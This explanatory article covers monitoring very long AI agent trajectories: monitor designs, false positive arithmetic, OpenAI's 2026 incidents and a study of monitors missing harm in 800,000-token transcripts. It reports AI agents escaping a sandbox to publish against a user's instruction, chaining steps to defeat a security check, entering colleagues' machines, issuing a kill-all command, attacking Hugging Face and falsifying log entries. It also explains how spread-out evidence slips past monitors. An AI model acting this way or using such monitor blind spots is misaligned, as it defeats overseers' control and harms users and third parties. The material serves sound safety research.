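# Monitoring AI agents whose records are too long for one monitor to read

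## What a monitor reads and how an agent's record outgrows it

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line, a file system or a web browser. The model writes a command, software runs it and returns the result, and the model reads the result and writes the next command. This repeats until the task ends or somebody stops it. Developers and companies that run agents often have a second model, called a monitor, read the record of this work and flag harmful or unauthorised behaviour, such as copying customer data to an outside server or switching off a firewall that nobody asked the agent to touch. Some monitors are full language models and others are much smaller classifiers.

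Suppose a company asks a coding agent to move an old billing program to a new database. The agent takes 600 actions, such as opening files, editing them, running tests and reading error messages. If each action, together with the reasoning before it and the result after it, takes up about 1,000 tokens, the whole record is 600,000 tokens long. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts it at roughly four characters, or three-quarters of an English word, so the record is about 450,000 words, the length of four or five novels. This estimate is rough because the number of tokens per word varies with the model and the kind of text.

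### The record and the window

Whether a monitor can take in those 600,000 tokens depends on its context window, the most tokens a model accepts at once. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows*, most current Claude models have a window of 1 million tokens and the rest have 200,000. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, of which at most 922,000 can be input. OpenAI's *Compare models* lists the same window for the company's newest top model, which, judging by its price, appears to be the GPT-6.2 Astra covered in Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó dos modelos nuevos para ChatGPT* (2026).

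The billing record therefore fits into the larger windows but is three times too long for the smaller ones. The margin is thinner than it looks, because the monitor's instructions, reasoning and verdict also count toward the limit. At 1,000 tokens per action, the record of an agent that took 1,000 actions would already be longer than the input GPT-6 Astra accepts.

The full record of an agent's run is called its trajectory. *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025) writes it as an alternating sequence, (a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, ..., aₙ, oₙ), preceded by the original question or instruction. Each a is what the model wrote at one step, including its reasoning and tool call, and each o is what the tool returned. In the simplest kind of agent, the model rereads everything so far before it writes the next a, so on long jobs it reaches the limit of its context window.

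A transcript is the text of all or part of a trajectory as a monitor receives it, and it can differ from the trajectory itself. Some reasoning never reaches the monitor because the developer does not show it. On older Claude models, Anthropic's software also drops earlier reasoning as the conversation continues, so a copy of the agent's final context would lack most of the model's reasoning.

Anthropic recommends compaction as the main strategy for long agentic work. When the conversation approaches the context window's limit, software summarises the earlier part and the agent continues from the summary. Anthropic says that its model Claude Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens in long-running tasks, which is more than any of the windows above can hold. An agent's record can therefore be several times as long as the agent's own window. After a compaction, a monitor that receives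 only the agent's current context reads a summary in place of the early actions, unless the company has kept the originals.

Runs about the size of the billing example already exist, and they are messier than a single list of steps. *QwenGyre* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks, describes an agent that used Anthropic's Claude Code to build a Python analytics library of nine packages from a written specification. The run took 636 requests and 1,347 messages. The main agent called on sub-agents five times, each with its own context, and after some compaction the run consisted of ten separate strands. According to the paper, joining two agents' conversations would show a model messages it had not seen when it wrote its output. This matters for monitoring as well as training, because whether a sub-agent disobeyed a prohibition depends on whether anyone had told it of the prohibition.

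A session is one continuous run with one context. The billing job might take a single session, or the company might start a new one every morning for a week. Someone who misuses an agent can also spread a campaign over many sessions and several accounts.

### Recall, false positives and rare harm

A monitor's recall is the share of harmful cases that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Judging a monitor takes both rates, since one that flagged every case would have perfect recall but also a false positive rate of 100%.

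If a company's agents produce 10,000 transcripts in a month and 10 of them contain real harm, the base rate, or share of transcripts that are harmful, is 0.1 per cent. A monitor with 90 per cent recall flags 9 of the 10. With a false positive rate of 1 per cent, it also flags about 100 of the 9,990 harmless transcripts. Reviewers then have about 109 transcripts to read, of which about one in twelve is harmful. If 1,000 of the 10,000 transcripts were harmful, the same monitor at the same rates would produce 900 correct flags and 90 false ones, so about ten in eleven flagged transcripts would be harmful.

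When harm is rare, whether a monitor is usable depends largely on its false positive rate. In the first example, cutting that rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent leaves about 10 false flags beside the 9 true ones. Raising recall from 90 to 100 per cent adds only one true flag, though it may be the one that matters. Many monitors return a score, and the company chooses the threshold above which a transcript is flagged. Lowering the threshold can raise recall and the false positive rate but can't reduce either, so a fair comparison of two monitors holds the false positive rate fixed and compares recall.

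The meaning of a false positive rate also depends on what counts as a case. A rate of 1 per cent per transcript is tolerable for many purposes, but 1 per cent per action would mean about six false flags in a harmless run of 600 actions.

### Three ways to miss the harm

The most obvious problem is that the record does not fit in the monitor's context. *KLong* (2026), a paper on training agents for extremely long tasks, notes that such tasks often produce trajectories longer than the model's maximum context. If the billing job grew to 3,000 actions, its record would reach 3 million tokens, and a request to a Claude model to read it would return the error "prompt is too long" instead of a verdict. Somebody then has to cut the record, summarise it or leave parts out, and the monitor will miss harm in any part it isn't given.

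A monitor can also miss harm in a record that fits in its context window. At action 371, the agent runs its usual test command and, at the end of the same line, uploads the file of database passwords to an unfamiliar address. The upload takes up perhaps 30 of the record's 600,000 tokens. The monitor receives the full record and reports no harm. Two terms describe this kind of failure. Context rot is the fall in a model's reliability as its input grows, and dilution is the shrinking influence of a short relevant passage as irrelevant text piles up around it.

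In other cases the evidence is split across sessions that the monitor never sees together. On Monday the agent adds a feature to the billing program that loads extra code from an address in a settings file. On Thursday, in a new session, it changes that address to one outside the company. Each transcript on its own could pass for ordinary maintenance. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) describes a stricter form of the problem, in which no single transcript could settle the matter. For example, a service that holds data for many customers might give one of them a delivery address. If the address looks like any other, the transcript reads the same whether the address belongs to that customer or to someone else. Finding out would require rerunning the request with the other customer's data changed and checking whether the answer changes too. In formal methods, the branch of computer science that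 proves things about programs, a property whose violation can only be shown by comparing two runs is called a 2-safety hyperproperty.

These problems need different remedies. A larger context window can fit the 3-million-token record, but it doesn't help a monitor that read line 371 and missed its importance. A monitor that read more closely would catch line 371, but it would still find nothing wrong with Monday's session on its own. To catch that problem, the monitoring system has to keep Monday's evidence until Thursday.

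### Harm in one step and spread evidence

The upload at action 371 does its harm in one step, and anyone who knew roughly what the job was would object to that command even if they read nothing else. The agent could also carry out the same theft over several steps. At action 40 it opens the password file, which the migration requires. At action 220 it writes a small function that converts text into characters a web address can contain. At action 510 it sends a routine-looking usage report to an outside server, and the web address it uses includes a long string that the function produced from the passwords. Each step has an innocent explanation, and only a reader who connects all three sees the theft. This is spread evidence, which can lie within one transcript, as here, or across sessions, as with the settings file.

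Distance between related events in a record can also cause false positives. Deleting a database looks alarming on its own but is proper if the user asked for it 400 actions earlier. A monitor that reads the deletion without the request would wrongly flag it.

### Designs for reading a long record

A full-transcript monitor reads the whole transcript in one pass and gives one verdict. If the transcript fits in its context window, the monitor sees all the evidence in the session, along with all the irrelevant text.

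A chunked monitor scores pieces of the transcript separately and combines the scores, for instance by taking the highest. *OwlSight* (2026) works this way, though it monitors models' written reasoning rather than agents' actions. It cuts the reasoning into windows that overlap by about 6,144 tokens, repeats the task and the question to be judged in each one, and scores every window at evaluation. In training, a window and its repeated instructions can total 33,024 tokens. If the instructions took 3,024, each window would hold 30,000 tokens of the record and begin 23,856 tokens after the previous one, so the billing trajectory would need 25 windows. The upload at action 371 would be much easier to notice among 30,000 tokens than among 600,000. But actions 40, 220 and 510 would fall into three different windows, and each of the 25 readings could raise a false alarm.

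Careless cutting causes further problems. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) argues that naive chunking separates actions from their observations, so that a command falls in one piece and its result in the next. The paper's system, STITCH, looks for safe places to cut between a minimum and a maximum length, carries a sliding memory from piece to piece, and merges its readings of the pieces at the end. STITCH grades the quality of trajectories rather than their safety, but a monitor looking for harm also has to choose where to cut.

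A sequential monitor judges one step at a time and carries forward the earlier text or a running summary of it. It can in principle connect action 510 with action 40 if the summary still mentions the password file.

In hierarchical summarisation, a model summarises pieces of the record, and a model then summarises and judges those summaries. The final input can be short even when the record runs to millions of tokens, but if the first summaries omit a detail, later steps cannot recover it.

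A stateful monitor stores evidence from earlier sessions and uses it to judge new ones. It is the one design of these meant to connect Monday's feature with Thursday's change of address. It can do so only if it stored the relevant evidence on Monday, when nothing yet looked wrong.

### Checking afterwards and checking in time

Any of these monitors can work on a finished record. The company then learns what happened and can change passwords, restore files or close an account, but it cannot retrieve data that has already left its systems. A finished record shows the monitor how each step turned out and what the agent did next. The monitor can also take longer to run, and a false alarm takes up a few minutes of a reviewer's time without interrupting anyone else's work.

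Checking an agent while someone can still stop it is harder than reviewing its record later, because the monitor has only the steps so far and must produce a result before the next action runs or soon after. OpenAI describes automated checks of this kind for GPT-6 Astra, designed to block harmful responses. A false alarm at this stage halts legitimate work, so the company will probably want a lower false positive rate than it would accept in a later review.

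In intermediate arrangements, the agent keeps working while the monitor reads the new material at intervals. If the monitor reads after every 50 actions, it reaches the upload of action 371 at action 400, too late to prevent the upload but early enough to stop the remaining 200 actions. When the evidence is spread across the record, even a check before every action gives little warning. At action 40 there is no theft to detect, and at action 220 there is hardly any more evidence of one. The evidence is complete only when the agent proposes action 510, and to prevent the theft the monitor has to connect that request with two steps from hundreds of actions earlier before allowing it.

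## OpenAI's long-running research model and the move to whole-trajectory monitoring

In 2026 OpenAI ran into several of these problems with an unreleased general-purpose model built to work unattended for very long periods. Around May the company announced that the model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's claim about how often one distance can recur among points in a plane. A limited number of people inside OpenAI were also using the model for other work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), posted on 20 July, describes what went wrong.

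The model took unwanted actions that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI says it could identify these actions because the deployment was small and monitored. It paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, trained the model further and rebuilt the safeguards. It then restored access, again on a limited basis.

### An hour spent getting out of a sandbox

One failure occurred in an internal evaluation based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a real improvement, a new way to lower the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) towards the end of training. It had been told to post results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but under the contest's own instructions, entrants submit results as a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public site GitHub.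 The model followed the contest's instructions. Its sandbox, the closed-off environment it ran in, blocked outside access, so the model spent about an hour looking for a weakness, found one and opened the pull request.

Earlier models had given up on the pull request when they could not get out of the sandbox, which helps explain why the existing evaluations missed the behaviour. An evaluation that stopped after twenty minutes would probably have recorded no escape.

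A monitor needs different information to flag each part of this episode. It could flag the sandbox escape without knowing the task. Contest entrants are supposed to open pull requests, so opening one was a violation only because the user had told the model to post only to Slack. A monitor that no longer had that instruction would have had no reason to flag the pull request.

OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other entrants had already read it. Six later record submissions cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was testing on the same contest. Luckily, OpenAI's model had disclosed only a training technique.

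### A monitor that can pause the run

Many safety controls for AI assistants judge one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. In another task, OpenAI's model took a series of steps that each passed a security check but together defeated the check's purpose.

The model had also written, in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it meant to get around the check. A monitor could have caught it from those statements without piecing the actions together. The case shows the weakness of checking actions one at a time, but gives little evidence that a monitor can recognise a harmful sequence from the actions alone. A model that had not stated its intent would have been a harder test.

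The new monitor reads the whole trajectory as it grows and looks for signs that the model is bypassing a safety boundary or a constraint set by the user. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews the model's actions and can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also made it easier for users to inspect long sessions, including the actions taken and the points where the monitor intervened.

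OpenAI does not say how often the monitor reads the trajectory, whether an action waits while the monitor reads, or what happens when a trajectory is too long for the monitor's context window, all of which determine what the monitor can prevent.

Leaving the decision to users helps because they know what they asked for, while a monitor can only infer it from the record. But users also want the job finished, and they may have to judge hours of work they did not watch. Frequent false alarms would tempt them to let the agent continue without checking its work. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of the safeguards conservative and has since tuned the system to interrupt less. It says this has not weakened the safeguards, but it gives no figures for how many pauses were unnecessary.

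OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs. When it trained the new model to remember them better, the model stayed aligned for longer. OpenAI gives no numbers here either, and it does not claim that forgetting caused the NanoGPT episode. The finding could still explain some violations, since an agent may violate an instruction at action 500 because it was given at the start of the run and no longer has much influence. A monitor reading the same long record can have the same weakness, which later experiments measured, but its operator can repeat the user's instructions each time the monitor reads the record.

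### The replay test

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by rerunning the model in a small set of internal environments where it had misbehaved. The company reported that the safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and it judged every action they missed to be of low severity.

OpenAI published neither the number of misaligned actions nor the share caught, so nobody outside the company can work out the monitor's recall. "Considerably more" could mean a rise from two in ten to five in ten, or from five in ten to nine in ten. The replays also differed from the original runs, because the model behaves somewhat randomly and OpenAI could reconstruct the environments only imperfectly. A replay might contain a different violation from the original run, or none, so some of the improvement could come from violations that happened to be easier to spot.

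The replay used environments where the model had already failed, and OpenAI had built new evaluations from failures it observed in deployment. If these failures overlap, as seems likely, the test mainly shows that OpenAI fixed problems it knew about. The post also gives no false positive rate.

OpenAI describes three of the missed cases. In one, the model started a second coding agent with a setting that let that agent act without approval, although the job did not require this. In another, after a resource disappeared, the model began logging in to other running machines that belonged to the same user and tried unsuccessfully to enter machines belonging to other employees, all without good reason. In the third, after its commands kept hanging, the model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on that machine, but the command timed out before it took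 effect.

The last two are low in severity judged by the damage done, but they look worse judged by what the model attempted, because in other circumstances the kill order might have run and the model might have gotten into the colleagues' machines. A company that wants to know how its monitor will perform with a more capable model should probably grade the attempt. The claim that all the misses were minor depends on where the line between minor and serious is drawn, and an outside reviewer with the same records could have drawn it elsewhere.

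OpenAI restored limited access after this test. By 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, praised the company for taking the model offline and reporting the episode candidly. He accepted monitoring as one layer of defence but doubted that it could keep working against models that persistently try to escape their restrictions and get better at it. He thought that repeatedly fixing the latest symptom would let the underlying problem grow.

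### The March monitor and the evidence from employee reports

OpenAI was monitoring whole conversations before this. In March 2026 it described a system that monitored 99.9 per cent of its internal coding traffic. Most of the rest came from bespoke or local set-ups. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then among the company's most powerful models, and it received everything the agent had seen and done, including tool calls and reasoning. More severe cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes. The system had found agents working around restrictions and trying to upload files to the public internet, but no sabotage or scheming.

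The main addition in July was the ability to stop a run in progress. Whether a 30-minute delay is short enough depends on what triggers the alert. If a monitor had flagged the NanoGPT model's first attempts to break out of its sandbox, a person could have reviewed the case before the hour was up, but an alert triggered by the pull request would have reached that person after the result was public.

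The 99.9 per cent figure measures coverage, the share of traffic that the monitor reads, and not the monitor's recall. OpenAI said that the monitor had flagged every case that employees reported independently, as well as others that they had not.

This agreement is useful, because OpenAI would have known that something was badly wrong if the monitor had missed incidents that busy employees noticed in passing. But OpenAI can learn little from the comparison about incidents that neither the employees nor the monitor noticed. Suppose that agents misbehave 100 times in a month, with 40 conspicuous cases, such as a deleted folder, and 60 quiet ones. Employees report 10 of the conspicuous cases. The monitor catches all 40 conspicuous cases and 15 of the quiet ones. It has then flagged everything the employees reported and 45 cases they did not, but it has missed 45 of the 100.

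If there were only a few reports, the monitor's recall would be uncertain even for conspicuous cases. If its recall on them is r and its successes are independent, the chance that it catches all n reported cases is rⁿ. With 20 reports and a recall of 86 per cent, that chance is 0.86²⁰, or about 5 per cent. A perfect score on 20 reports therefore rules out a very poor monitor, but is still barely consistent with one that misses about a seventh of the incidents employees would notice.

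Planting known violations in the traffic gives better evidence about missed cases, as does a closer reading of records that the monitor passed. OpenAI has since adopted a version of the second method. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, which covers a company post of 29 October 2026, OpenAI sends a random 5 per cent of the activity that passes its first screening to a more thorough reviewer. If that reviewer finds one violation in the sample, about 20 probably passed the screening. This estimate is too low if the second reviewer misses some of the same violations as the first.

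Outside review can expose other faults that employee reports would be unlikely to reveal. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that two safety organisations found gaps in the system as it was up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has closed these gaps, but the reviewers have not verified this.

OpenAI's monitoring also had gaps outside coding traffic. On 11 July, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations began an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Diario TI's Spanish-language article *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI had no monitors for misaligned behaviour running in the evaluations where the incident began. OpenAI later ran its newer monitors on a replay of the recorded behaviour. They raised an alert at a point in the recording about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox and more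 than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face. OpenAI has published no independent validation of this test. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November, monitoring covered all internal deployments in which models use tools.

### How much there is to read

In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on its own agents in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. That averages roughly one decision every 80 seconds for each running agent.

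An online monitor checks every action before it runs, usually within seconds. It blocked about one decision in 47,000, which came to more than 21,000 blocks in the month, or nearly 700 a day. A second system reads the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of the most pressing cases a week go to a person, and automated reviewers settle the rest.

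Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the second system flags one or two transcripts in every 1,000. If both figures describe the same traffic, the system reads between 50 and 100 million transcripts a week. A billion decisions a month is about 226 million a week, which would leave fewer than five decisions per transcript. Either the system covers much more than these research and engineering agents, or many of its "transcripts" are far shorter than a 600-action run. The published rates also count only what the monitors flagged or blocked, so they don't show how many of those decisions were correct or how much harm got through.

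Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes an August expansion of OpenAI's monitoring that used extra computing power, estimated at 20 per cent of what the monitored models use to produce their output. Small classifiers read the model's internal activity at every token it generates and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If the alert is for a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

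By October, OpenAI had put a reviewing model between the classifiers and the investigators. According to NDTV Profit, this reviewer reads an agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. Internal coding traffic and the most advanced training runs skip the classifiers and go straight to the reviewer. It reads these at the end of each turn and at every compaction, so it should see each stretch of work before a summary replaces it. An investigator can read across all the agent's context windows, but only in cases the reviewer has flagged.

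This saves a lot of reading, since few records need to be read in full. But the whole trajectory is read only if part of it looks suspicious. In the password theft described earlier, with its steps at actions 40, 220 and 510, a reviewer that found each recent stretch harmless would never call the investigator that could connect the steps.

### Reading the records of the Hugging Face attack

Reading whole trajectories can go wrong even when investigators know that an incident took place. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the AI safety group Redwood Research sent three people to OpenAI for six days to study the agents behind the Hugging Face attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them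 joined the attack. The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning. Most were very long, often many millions of tokens.

If the transcripts averaged 5 million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 250 hours to read each one and 325,000 hours to read all 1,300. The investigators instead gave the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, which often managed large trees of sub-agents. OpenAI eventually let them process 400 million tokens a minute. At that rate, a model could read the whole collection once in about 15 minutes, assuming the same average length. The investigation used roughly $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, or about $300 per transcript, but this covered many rounds of searching and analysis, so it doesn't indicate what routine monitoring would cost.

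The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages. Their writing was often hard to understand, and they often failed to highlight the most important findings. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues tried to check the work by hand, but transcript extracts made little sense without the long context around them, so they had to take much of the analysis on trust. They believed that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the investigation would have been infeasible without AI in the time they had.

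Most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity. Agents had deliberately falsified entries in more than 7 per cent of transcripts, though the only falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests.

The investigators also worried about using GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. Copies of it made up about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack, so it was partly reviewing its own conduct. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have detected any. They did find that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, its write-up did not make clear that an agent's action was plainly malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second analysis agent review the same behaviour, it replied that the first might have made the action sound too concerning.

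## Dangerous actions missed in 800,000-token coding transcripts

Investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not count what their analysis agents had overlooked, because nobody knew everything the transcripts contained. To measure misses, researchers need long transcripts in which they already know where the harm is. Martin and Roger made such transcripts from ordinary coding work for *Classifier Context Rot*. The 2026 preprint came out of a research fellowship at Anthropic and has not been peer reviewed. Their starting point was that coding agents' transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens, while the benchmarks for monitors rarely contain any over 100,000.

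The term context rot is a little older. Willison (2025) credits it to a Hacker News commenter who had seen the output of Google's Gemini 2.5 start to get worse at around 100,000 tokens. The commenter was describing a model that accumulates its own distractions and dead ends. A monitor only reads another model's record, so it was unclear whether its output would get worse in the same way.

### Two kinds of test transcript

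For the simpler test, Martin and Roger took a clean Claude Code transcript and added a harmful command to one of the agent's calls to Bash, a common command-line language. The command either sent some of the user's data to an address on Amazon's cloud service or downloaded a script from the web and ran it. The upload at action 371 of the billing job is the same kind of harm.

In the subtler test, an agent maliciously disables a firewall. The transcript comes from MonitorBench, a benchmark of agent transcripts. Engineers sometimes have good reasons to change a firewall, so the monitor has to compare the action with the task the agent was given. Martin and Roger added harmless Claude Code transcripts either only before the harmful one or both before and after it.

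Padding of this sort isolates the effect of length, because the short and long versions contain the same harmful actions and the added work has no bearing on them. If a monitor flags the short version but not the long one, the extra text is the likely reason, though randomness in the model's answers could also change the verdict. If a researcher instead compared short and long transcripts that agents happened to produce, the long ones would also come from harder jobs and contain different harm and more borderline behaviour, any of which could lower a monitor's recall.

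The test does not show whether monitors do worse because of the amount of extra text or because of its content. A coding transcript is full of commands that look a little like the harmful one, and these could distract a monitor in a way that other text would not. Earlier experiments suggest that length matters even without such distractions. Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025), in *Context Rot*, kept their tasks simple, such as copying out a series of repeated words, and still found that performance fell as the input grew, often unevenly. According to Product Talk's *Context Rot*, Du and colleagues replaced everything except the relevant passage with blank spaces in a 2025 experiment, and the models still did worse on longer inputs.

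### A true-or-false verdict

The monitors were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each at several levels of reasoning effort. Martin and Roger gave them an instruction similar to the one Anthropic uses when it checks its own agents' records after the fact. The instruction listed the kinds of harm to look for, such as acting against the user's intent, weakening security and undermining oversight. After the transcript, they added advice to be suspicious but balanced, with notes on legitimate activities that the monitor should not flag. The monitor had to give a verdict of true or false on the first line of its reply.

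A true-or-false verdict has no threshold to adjust, so Martin and Roger slightly tuned the wording of the instruction for each model until the model flagged fewer than 2 per cent of clean transcripts. They did not measure the rate more precisely, so one model might have flagged 0.1 per cent and another 1.9 per cent, which would have given the second an unfair advantage in recall. They therefore put more trust in comparisons of one model with itself at different transcript lengths than in comparisons between models.

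A false positive rate of 2% is also lenient. In the earlier example of 10,000 transcripts a month, it would allow about 200 false flags, compared with at most 10 true ones.

### What the monitors missed

After 800,000 tokens of harmless activity, the three models missed the subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often as in the original transcripts.

These multiples don't show how much a monitor misses in long transcripts unless we also know its miss rate in short ones. If a monitor misses a share m of cases in short transcripts and k times that share in long ones, its recall on the long ones is 1 − km. Recall falls from 90 per cent to 80 if m is 10 per cent and k is 2, but from 99 per cent to 70 if m is 1 per cent and k is 30. No monitor can miss more than 100 per cent of cases, so the monitor with the largest multiple, thirty, must have missed at most one in thirty cases in short transcripts,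 or about 3.3 per cent. It may or may not have been the worst of the three on long ones.

All three models were also much worse at detecting the obvious commands in a long transcript than in a short one, and none caught every command at the greater length. Yet they could identify these commands when Martin and Roger cut the transcript off immediately after the harmful call. So the models could recognise a theft of data as harmful, but were less able to notice it among everything else in a long transcript.

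Recall also depended on where the command appeared. Monitors missed it most often when Martin and Roger inserted it in the middle of the transcript, particularly when the model answered without extended thinking, the setting that lets a model reason at length before it replies. Dilution would explain why recall falls with length, but not why it is lower in the middle than at either end.

Detection was lowest in the firewall test with 500,000 harmless tokens before the harmful part and 100,000 after it, where a monitor without extended thinking caught about 5 per cent of cases. For comparison, flagging 2 per cent of transcripts at random would catch 2 per cent. Opus 4.6 with extended thinking also got worse, but by much less.

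In the billing job, the upload at action 371 is well inside the record, with about 370,000 tokens before it and 229,000 after it. A monitor that reads the finished record once, without reasoning first, would face conditions close to those of this test. The upload is more blatant than the firewall change, which should make it easier to catch, but it is uncertain how much easier because the monitors also missed obvious commands. Tests on short transcripts therefore tend to overstate how well a monitor will protect people from a long-running agent.

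### More reasoning and more frequent checks

Martin and Roger found that recall usually rose when a model reasoned more. This may be partly due to the reply format, which requires a model without extended thinking to answer true or false before it writes any analysis. With extended thinking, the model can first go through the suspicious commands one by one.

There were two exceptions. Opus 4.6 did not use a larger thinking budget, so raising the limit changed little. GPT-5.4 gained nothing from a larger budget on the firewall test when the padding came first. An operator can let a model think for longer, but the model may stop early or use the extra thinking on the wrong part of the record.

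The next remedy is to read the record repeatedly as it grows. Each time, the monitor reads everything up to the latest action and gives a verdict. A harmful action is then near the end of the text in at least one reading, where the monitor is more likely to notice it. Checking after every action takes a lot of compute, so Martin and Roger also tried checking after only a sample of the actions. Detection improved as the checks became more frequent.

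Anthropic already monitored its staff's agents in this way. Its sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 describes a monitor that runs on at least 10 per cent of the code edits and Bash commands in Claude Code, for more than 90 per cent of employees. Each time, it analyses all the actions in the trajectory, not only the latest one. If every action in the billing job had an independent 10 per cent chance of triggering a check, the monitor would first read the upload, on average, nine actions after it happened. About 9,000 tokens of later work would follow the upload at that point, compared with 229,000 at the end of the run. The monitor would read the transcript about 22 more times by then, but would be less and less likely to catch the upload if it moved towards the middle of the transcript.

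The benefit depends heavily on the sampling rate. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), by August 2026 a monitor running on Claude Opus 4.8 read both prompt and output for 25 per cent of the impactful tool calls from common coding agents, but for only 0.2 per cent of most other internal traffic involving tools. If the lower rate applied separately to each action of the billing job, the chance that the monitor would check at least one action from 371 onward would be 1 − 0.998²³⁰, or about 37 per cent. In most such runs no monitor would read the upload, so a monitor's skill with long records would make no difference.

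The same account lists another monitor, running on Opus 4.6, that reads only the agent's new output. It covers all outputs with extended thinking from the common agent set-ups. This should avoid much of the length problem, because the monitor does not have to read 370,000 tokens of earlier work to reach the latest command. However, the monitor also doesn't see what the user asked for unless the agent restates it.

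Repeated checks don't shorten the text that comes before the harm, and in the 800,000-token test all the padding came before it. They also create more chances for a false alarm. A monitor that runs after 10 per cent of actions, on average, would read a harmless run of 600 actions about 60 times. If each reading had an independent 2 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or 70 per cent. The readings are far from independent because they overlap so much, so the true figure would be somewhere between 2 and 70 per cent. An operator who adds checks has to measure the false positive rate per run again.

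### Reminders after each tool call

The monitors could spot an obvious command at the very end of a transcript, so Martin and Roger tried to recreate that situation throughout the record. After each tool call, they inserted a reminder to look for malicious actions. The monitor still read the transcript only once. If each reminder takes 30 tokens, inserting one after each of the billing job's 600 actions would add 18,000 tokens, or 3 per cent.

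The reminders improved detection of the obvious commands but did not help with the subtler firewall transcripts when these had 300,000 tokens of padding on each side. Plausibly, a reminder prompts the model to check the command just before it, which is enough when the command is plainly a theft. To flag a firewall change, the model also has to relate the command to the task and to the agent's surrounding actions, and a general reminder doesn't supply those connections.

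Reminders that repeated the user's own instructions might do better, but the ones in this study asked only about malicious actions.

### Fine-tuning on 65,000-token examples

Martin and Roger also tried to fix this weakness by fine-tuning GPT-4.1, an older model, through OpenAI's service. They trained it on monitoring tasks with 65,000-token inputs, about a twelfth as long as the padding in the main test.

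One training set consisted of genuine transcripts with one-line attacks inserted, and it used the same instruction as the evaluation. The model fine-tuned on it became much better at finding inserted commands, as expected given how similar the training and the test were. On the firewall transcripts with padding in front, any improvement was too small to be statistically significant.

The other training set did not involve agents. A program generated artificial logs and a policy for judging them, and the model had to find the entries that broke the policy. In one version, the log recorded a company's spending approvals, and the policy stated which employees needed approval for which transactions. The task resembles monitoring because the answer depends on a few lines in a long, repetitive document. Software can also produce any number of examples with known answers. Training on these logs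 slightly improved the model's results on the inserted commands but made it worse on the firewall test. Adding more varied logs did not fix this.

The authors think neither set is good enough to train a monitor. They suspect that the larger gain came mostly from making the model more alert to out-of-place Bash commands, but they also take it as evidence that models can classify long texts better than they do with prompting alone. That inference is reasonable for the inserted commands, since a modest amount of training raised the score a lot. It has little support so far for the firewall test, because neither kind of training produced a clear gain there.

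### Real long runs and padded ones

A real 800,000-token run differs from several unrelated transcripts joined end to end. Most of the work in a real run concerns one job, so a harmful detour might stand out more, and the agent's later steps may refer back to it. But a real run can also contain earlier permissions and partly relevant events that make the same action harder to judge. Tests that use joined transcripts could therefore overstate or understate how often monitors miss dangerous actions, and the direction of the error may vary from case to case.

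The test material was also narrow. The clean transcripts came from one author's own use of Claude Code, and the subtle harm was switching off a firewall. That is too little variety to establish how much recall a company would lose on its own traffic. The sample is also thin for checking the false positive limit. To be 95 per cent sure that a monitor's false positive rate is below 2 per cent, a researcher needs about 150 independent clean transcripts with no flags, and one person's coding transcripts are not fully independent of one another.

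Research on agents' own work gives some reason to separate the effect of a long context from the effect of a long job. In the decision-making tasks of *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), each doubling of the number of dependent steps cut an agent's odds of success by roughly a third. This held with or without padding in the context, although success was lower throughout with padding. Shortening the context made the decline steeper. These findings are compatible with the monitoring results, because an agent that makes an error at step 5 carries it into step 6, while a monitor has no chain of actions to keep intact. Agents and their monitors may therefore deteriorate at different rates and need different remedies.

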